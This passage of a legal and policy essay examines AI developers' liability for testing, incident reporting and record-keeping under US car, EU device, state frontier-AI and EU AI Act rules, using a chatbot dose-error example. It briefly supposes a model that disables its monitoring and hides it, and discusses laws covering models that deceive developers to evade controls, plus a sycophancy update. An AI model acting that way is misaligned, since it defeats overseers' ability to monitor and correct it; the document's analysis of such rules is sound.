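Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises a book of jury research that includes Viscusi's study. The research was largely funded by Exxon, which was appealing a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Vidmar argues that the simulated trials were very brief, favoured the plaintiffs, and left out features of real trials such as the defendant's arguments about damages. Real punitive awards are also uncommon. Florida's state courts had about 23 a year from 1989 to 1998, and about 7% of these, or fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases.

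Viscusi's experiment also involved companies that had decided an improvement was not worth its cost, not a company that tested its product, found a danger and fixed it. The results therefore give a developer a reason not to put a price on lives in writing, but much less reason to stop looking for wrong doses.

Still, companies may not make that distinction. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) argues that the verdicts helped create the culture behind GM's ignition-switch failure. The car makers had done detailed studies of costs and risks in the 1970s and 1980s, but GM's 315-page investigation of the switch mentioned no such study, and the company told staff to avoid words such as "defect". The explanation is plausible, especially since some employees thought GM's lawyers did not want notes taken at safety meetings. But engineers also misunderstood how the switch affected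 the airbags, a mistake unrelated to juries.

The verdicts against Meta could have a similar effect on research into social media and chatbots. It is too soon to tell, and a company that drops a study is unlikely to announce it.

### What a company risks by not testing

A company that doesn't test also takes a legal risk. Manufacturers have a duty to test, so a jury may find a company negligent for not testing, and a manager who cancels a test to avoid bad news may be willfully blind. Berger noted that juries often found against the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, despite strong scientific evidence that it did not cause birth defects. The maker's failure to test the drug properly seems to have strongly influenced the juries.

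Good testing can also help a company defend itself, as OpenAI is trying to do in the Raine case. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence law, company lawyers can tell executives that following the best testing practices will provide some protection. Under strict liability, that advice would be much less persuasive.

Developers also need tests to build a product that works. The threat of liability does not always stop a company from publishing what it finds. OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users were in crisis two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, but it left out its rate of bad replies, which would have been more useful to a plaintiff.

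### Keeping safety research out of court

One remedy is to stop plaintiffs from using a company's safety research against it. American law already does this in a few areas. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to safety organisations, and hospitals generally do not have to give those analyses to plaintiffs. Plaintiffs can still obtain the patient's medical records.

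A broad privilege for AI safety research would deprive injured people of some of their best evidence. With one in place, the Los Angeles plaintiff could not have shown jurors Meta's study of teenagers. A developer could also find a danger, keep selling the product and use the privilege to keep the result secret. Attorney-client privilege is narrower because it does not protect the underlying facts.

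Viscusi wants to protect companies from punitive damages imposed simply because they analysed a risk. A better compromise would let jurors see the test results and what the company did about them, but not the value it put on a life. This would hurt plaintiffs less, but they could lose strong evidence against a company that valued its customers' lives at almost nothing.

### Making ignorance more expensive

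Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider extra damages for a developer that injures someone and fails to discover and disclose the incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so. A developer could also owe extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent investigators, and after a catastrophe its officers and directors could be personally liable for that failure. Developers and their leaders could face similar penalties if the company had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

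In the earlier example, doubling the damages would raise the expected cost of skipping the test from $250,000 to $500,000, so testing, at $300,000, would become the cheaper choice. But if victims could trace only 1% of the harm, the damages would have to be more than six times the harm. The penalties also apply only if somebody first proves that the developer caused an injury, which is harder if nobody has done the research. Ramakrishnan doubts that the penalties would be enough. Large penalties could also lead developers to withhold products that would benefit the public.

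Berger and Wagner wanted to ease plaintiffs' burden of proving causation when a manufacturer had not done enough research. This would help people whose injuries nobody has studied, but it could also make companies pay for harm they did not cause. Berger later proposed, with Aaron Twerski, letting patients recover damages for losing an informed choice about a drug, even if they could not prove that it had injured them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'* objects that a manufacturer could then be liable even if there had never been sound evidence that its drug caused the harm. The public can also lose access to a drug. Bendectin's maker withdrew it in 1983 amid the lawsuits, and American women did not get an approved equivalent until 2013.

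### Tests that a company cannot refuse

Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and give independent parties the power to check their work. An evaluator the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to report bad news. The developer may also avoid hiring anyone thorough, since it will then know about any defects the evaluator reports. Compulsory evaluation removes that choice, but it may require users to let outsiders examine their private conversations.

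Regulators do not always use their power to require tests. Wagner cites a finding that through 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency had required testing for only 4% of new chemicals. Another federal programme had tested 308 of the 594 chemicals agencies had nominated for cancer studies in animals, and each study took six to eight years. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes that courts treat a failure to test as a public nuisance, so they could order tests before anyone had proved an injury. Judges would then have to decide which tests were worth the money.

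Testing a chatbot for wrong doses is much easier than studying whether months of conversation worsen a user's depression. A regulator could ask a public chatbot 3,000 questions about children's medicines in a day, without the developer's help. The depression study would take far longer and require the developer's data. If the regulator held back every new version until such a study was finished, users would have to wait for improvements, including corrections to dangerous medical advice.

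Mandatory tests also cover only the failures that someone has thought of. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and a regulator might not have required one either. When a tester says that a new model feels slightly off, the developer still has to decide whether to investigate, knowing that a plaintiff may later read what it finds.

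## What records do these rules require?

A court that wants to establish what a developer knew has to rely on written records or people's memories, so a tester's feeling that a new model is slightly off is hard to prove years later unless someone wrote it down. American law requires car makers to keep much of this evidence, but it doesn't require a chatbot's developer to record how often the chatbot overstates a dose, or who in the company knew. The European Union will require more from some developers starting in December 2027.

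### What car makers must write down

A car maker that reports a safety defect has five working days to file, and its report must include a chronology of the "principal events" behind its decision. NHTSA requires the chronology to summarise warranty claims, field reports and other information, with the dates the manufacturer received them. These dates are useful because they are hard to dispute, unlike the date when engineers understood the problem.

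The manufacturer can submit the chronology after the initial report, once it has confirmed that the chronology is accurate. The chronology covers only the events that led to the decision, and the manufacturer chooses which events those are. If a vehicle violates a federal safety standard, a stricter rule requires the manufacturer to date every test and observation that indicated a violation "might or did exist". The stricter rule would suit learned systems better, because it captures the first bad test result as well as the meeting at which managers finally acted.

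Waymo's school bus report shows how much a chronology can leave out. Besides the missing day in October, the copy that NHTSA published does not show when Waymo received any of the 12 citations. It also gives no figures for how often Waymo's cars or human drivers passed stopped buses, so a reader cannot calculate the failure rate.

Makers of vehicles, tyres and child seats must also keep the underlying records about malfunctions "that may be related to motor vehicle safety" for ten years, up from five before 15 October 2024 (NHTSA, 2024). Because of the words "may be", the duty applies before anyone has decided that there is a defect. It covers "all documentary materials, films, tapes, and other information-storing media" (NHTSA, 2010), including internal emails that discuss a malfunction. It therefore covers a test result that reveals a malfunction, but probably not one that reveals none.

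The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted records kept for at least 20 years, noting that 44% of NHTSA's 43 open defect inquiries involved vehicles or equipment that had gone into production more than ten years earlier. NHTSA replied that manufacturers usually keep old records anyway, and that it can prove a defect from a vehicle's performance alone, citing *Wheels*. Performance can prove the defect, but a record of failures on the road does not prove what the manufacturer knew, and old emails may be the only evidence of that.

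Larger car makers send NHTSA quarterly counts of complaints and field reports under a separate early-warning rule. They still have to keep the records behind those counts for only five years. The counts do not include internal tests.

### Reporting a change in the rate

Unlike these car rules, Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation depends on a statistical test. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose people to unacceptable danger. The manufacturer must compare the new figures with the foreseeable frequency stated in its technical documentation. It must also choose the statistical method and observation period in advance, in its plan for monitoring the device.

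A general chatbot is probably not a medical device, but one sold for calculating doses probably is. Suppose the developer of such a chatbot expects three complaints a month about wrong doses, and treats nine or more in a month as a significant increase. If nothing has changed and the complaints are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.4% in any one month and roughly 4% in a year. But if the error rate doubled, the developer would have only a 15% chance of noticing in any one month, and would take more than six months on average. With a threshold of seven complaints, it would notice in two or three months on average, but the chance of a false alarm in a year would be about one in three.

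Complaints are a poor basis for the test because so few users complain. An automatic check that flags about 110 replies a day would reveal a doubling within a day. The choice of data therefore matters more than the choice of threshold, and article 88 leaves much of the choice of data to the manufacturer.

A larger gap in the rule is that it doesn't cover failures that occur at the predicted rate. If a manufacturer predicts that its chatbot will give 100 wrong doses a day, and it does, the manufacturer doesn't have to file a trend report. If a child falls seriously ill, a separate duty to report serious incidents applies. But the trend rule still requires the manufacturer to record how many failures it expects before they happen, and that record would be strong evidence for a plaintiff trying to prove statistical knowledge.

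### Fifteen days in California, 72 hours in New York

Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

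All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but their deadlines run from different events. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident. In Illinois, it has 72 hours from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. New York uses the same test, but the deadline can also run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states allow only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

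Suppose an engineer reads logs on Monday showing that a model disabled its monitoring and hid the fact, but her colleagues aren't convinced until Friday. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours probably started on Monday, because the facts already supported a reasonable belief. A developer in California could argue that it discovered the incident on Friday. The wording in New York and Illinois also defeats GM's argument in the X-car case that a company has no duty until it reaches its own conclusion.

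But somebody must still learn the facts. If nobody reads the logs for two months, none of the three deadlines clearly starts. None of these laws has a rule like the Consumer Product Safety Commission's, which assumes that a firm knows what a reasonably quick investigation would have found.

The laws also cover very few failures. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts if it results in death or injury, and so does a loss of control that injures someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot's mistaken answers caused ten children a day to overdose for a year, the harm would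 not meet this definition, because each overdose is a separate incident and a mistaken answer isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct.

The remaining category can apply when nobody has been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The laws exclude deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". But if a model deceives the people monitoring it during a test of its hacking skills, the developer may well have to report the deception, because the test was designed to elicit hacking.

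The rules cover internal evaluations mainly by requiring summaries of them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and every three months for models they use internally, unless they arrange a different schedule. The summaries need not cover wrong doses.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year, give it the materials it reasonably needs, and keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is deployed and five years afterward. The auditor checks the developer's safety framework, its published summaries and its statements about them. The required audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the act.

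The whistleblower provision may produce better evidence of knowledge. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the company to let staff who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously, and to share those concerns and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any who are accused. A record of what the directors received each quarter could help a plaintiff show the senior involvement that California requires for punitive damages, though it would cover only catastrophic risks and violations of the act.

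### The test records that New York dropped

The RAISE Act originally contained a rule much closer to what a court would need. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results they used to assess a model, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

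The 2026 amendment replaced the whole article and left this duty out. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows the remaining duty, which is to keep the unredacted version of any published document for five years. California and Illinois have the same rule. A developer that publishes a one-page summary of its tests with two lines redacted must therefore keep the unredacted summary, but need not keep the test results.

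Even the original rule applied only to "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, so it would not have covered the dose tests. But it would have established that a developer must be able to show how it reached its conclusions.

The amendment also changed what the state must prove about false statements. In 2025, the bill forbade developers to make false statements "knowingly". The final version forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk whether or not the developer knew, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that relies on this exception will want to show which test results it had when it made the statement, so it has a good reason to keep those records even though the law no longer requires them.

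### Logs and test reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further, but only for "high-risk" systems. Before release, the provider must prepare technical documentation, including test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and must keep it for ten years. The system must record events automatically, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, subject to data protection law. After release, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs.

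The provider of a high-risk system must also report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to one person's health. It must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days if someone has died. A single incident triggers this duty, whatever the system's failure rate.

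In 2026, the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, 2026). The stand-alone systems include those for hiring, education and credit assessment, and the products include medical devices (National Law Review, 2026). The monitoring and incident duties depend on the same high-risk classification, so they should have little practical effect before those dates.

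A general chatbot that sometimes answers medical questions is probably not a high-risk system. But if it runs on one of the most powerful general-purpose models, the model's provider has had a duty since August 2025 to document its evaluations and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The rules differ most in what they do about rare failures:

| Rule | What starts the deadline or duty | Internal evaluations | Rare failures |
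|---|---|---|---|
| US car recalls | Determining that a defect is safety-related | Included if they led to the decision | Covered if they amount to a safety defect |
| EU medical device trends | A statistically significant increase | May help to set the expected frequency | Covered only if they become more frequent or severe |
| California SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | Summaries on catastrophic risk | Mostly not covered |
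| New York RAISE Act | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Summaries on catastrophic risk | Mostly not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Summaries on catastrophic risk, with audits from 2028 | Mostly not covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Awareness of a serious incident, or a likely link to one | Signed and dated test reports | Covered if someone suffers serious harm |

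### What scholars would add

Researchers have proposed fuller records than most of these laws require. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that developers publish a short document with each model, describing its intended uses, the data they tested it on, how it performed for different groups of people and how they estimated the uncertainty in those results. Many developers now publish something similar, but a model card describes the model, so it usually doesn't show which manager read a result.

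Ramakrishnan's proposed extra damages and Diamantis's proposed test would not require a company to keep any records, but they would give it more reason to keep records and put them together.

### Deleted conversations

Even where no statute requires a record, a company must keep the records it has once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. American courts developed this duty, and Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal judge may do if electronic evidence is lost. The rule applies when a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and it cannot be replaced. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge may order only the measures needed to repair the damage. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive its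 opponent of the evidence.

Carelessness is therefore not enough for the harshest penalties. The rule also does not apply to evidence that never existed, so a developer that never logged its conversations has not violated it. The duty to test and the doctrine of willful blindness may still apply to that developer.

Keeping everything means keeping conversations that users wanted deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted to search ChatGPT's conversations for copies of its articles. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within about 30 days after a user deleted it. The newspaper argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to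 delete.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A district judge upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end it. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already saved. The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

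The order was very broad because nobody could say in advance which conversations contained the newspaper's articles. The relevant records should be easier to identify in a dose case. Suppose a parent writes that their child is in hospital after taking a dose the chatbot advised. The developer can now foresee a lawsuit, so it should keep that conversation, the test results on children's doses, and what its staff wrote about them. It should also keep a working copy of the model, because otherwise nobody can repeat the question and see how often the error occurs.

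The developer may also need to keep other users' conversations to show how common the error was. If its automatic check flags 110 suspected overdoses a day, storing only those would add up to about 40,000 conversations a year, out of more than 36 billion. It could remove the users' names from most of them. Storing only the flagged conversations is much better than keeping or deleting everything, though a plaintiff could reasonably ask for a random sample of the rest to find out what the check had missed. EU data protection law also lets a company refuse to erase personal data that it needs to establish or defend a legal claim.

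### A record of the dose error

A developer that wanted to be able to show what it knew could fill in one page whenever a test found a dangerous failure. Suppose a tester checks the chatbot on 3 March:

| Field | Entry | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 12, with the standing instructions in use on 3 March | Is this the product that gave the plaintiff a wrong dose? |
| Test set and sample size | 1,000 questions about children's doses, drawn at random from February's conversations, in English only | Was the testing adequate, and does it reflect ordinary use? |
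| Result and uncertainty | 10 wrong doses, or 1% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 1.8%), against a release limit of 0.1% | Did the developer know of the failure mode and its rate? |
| Projected failures | About 100 a day, and probably between 50 and 180, at 10,000 questions a day | Was the risk substantial, and was harm to somebody practically certain? |
| Who knew, and when | Head of medical safety on 3 March, vice-president for product on 4 March | Whose knowledge counts, and when did any deadline start? |
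| Decision and reasons | Keep answering, with an on-screen warning, while engineers build a filter, because refusing would withhold 9,900 correct answers a day | Did the developer consciously disregard the danger? |
| Trigger for review | Any reported injury, more than 140 flagged overdoses in a day, or 17 March at the latest | Did the developer avoid learning more? |

The confidence interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for mistakes by the person who graded the answers or a change in what parents ask in March. The words "in English only" record another limit of the test. If a Spanish-speaking family later suffers an overdose because of a decimal comma, the record will show that this test could not have revealed the error and that the developer knew it had not tested in Spanish.

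The trigger of 140 is based on the check's usual total of 110 flags a day. If the flags are independent, chance alone would push the total above 140 on only about one day in 400. A lower trigger would cause more unnecessary meetings, and a much higher one would hardly ever lead to a review.

No American statute described here requires any of the seven entries for this chatbot. If the chatbot were a high-risk system, the EU's AI Act would require its provider to document the version, the tests, their results and an assessment of the risks. The proposal for model cards covers much the same information. None of them clearly requires the names and dates in the fifth row, although a court deciding when the company knew would probably look at that row first.

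### How the record helps and hurts

Suppose one child took a wrong dose on 1 March, another on 6 March and a third on 25 March. All three families sue, and their lawyers obtain the page.

In the first case, the record helps the developer resist punitive damages, because it suggests that nobody there knew of the error until two days after the child fell ill. But it also shows that a tester could find the error with 1,000 questions. The family can argue that a careful developer would have asked those questions before release, which is enough for negligence.

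By 6 March, the head of medical safety and a vice-president knew that the chatbot was giving about 100 wrong doses a day. The developer can point to the warning and the work on a filter as evidence that it took the danger seriously. But its stated reason for continuing to answer is weak. On the earlier assumptions, about ten children a day would become seriously ill, though the warning would prevent some of these cases. Parents who got no answer could have asked a pharmacist. Jurors might well conclude that the developer weighed the danger and chose badly, and a bad enough choice can amount to conscious disregard. If the developer had told the chatbot on 3 March to refuse these questions, the same page would be some of its best evidence.

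The third family has the strongest case if nobody held the review due on 17 March. The developer set its own deadline, knew what was at stake and let the date pass. A developer should therefore not promise a review it does not expect to hold.

The rules of evidence also favour the plaintiffs, who can generally use a company's own statements against it. To prove its test results with its own records, the company usually has to show that someone with knowledge made the records at about the time of the test, and that making such records was its regular practice. Records may not qualify if the company writes them only when the results are good, or after a lawyer has contacted it.

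If the developer writes nothing down to protect itself, the tester can still testify about the ten wrong doses, and the vice-president's calendar may show a meeting on 4 March. Without a written record, the developer would also find it harder to prove that it had considered a filter, or that nobody knew of the error on 1 March. Prosecutors used Toyota's order to put nothing about the pedals in writing as part of their case that the company was hiding the defect.
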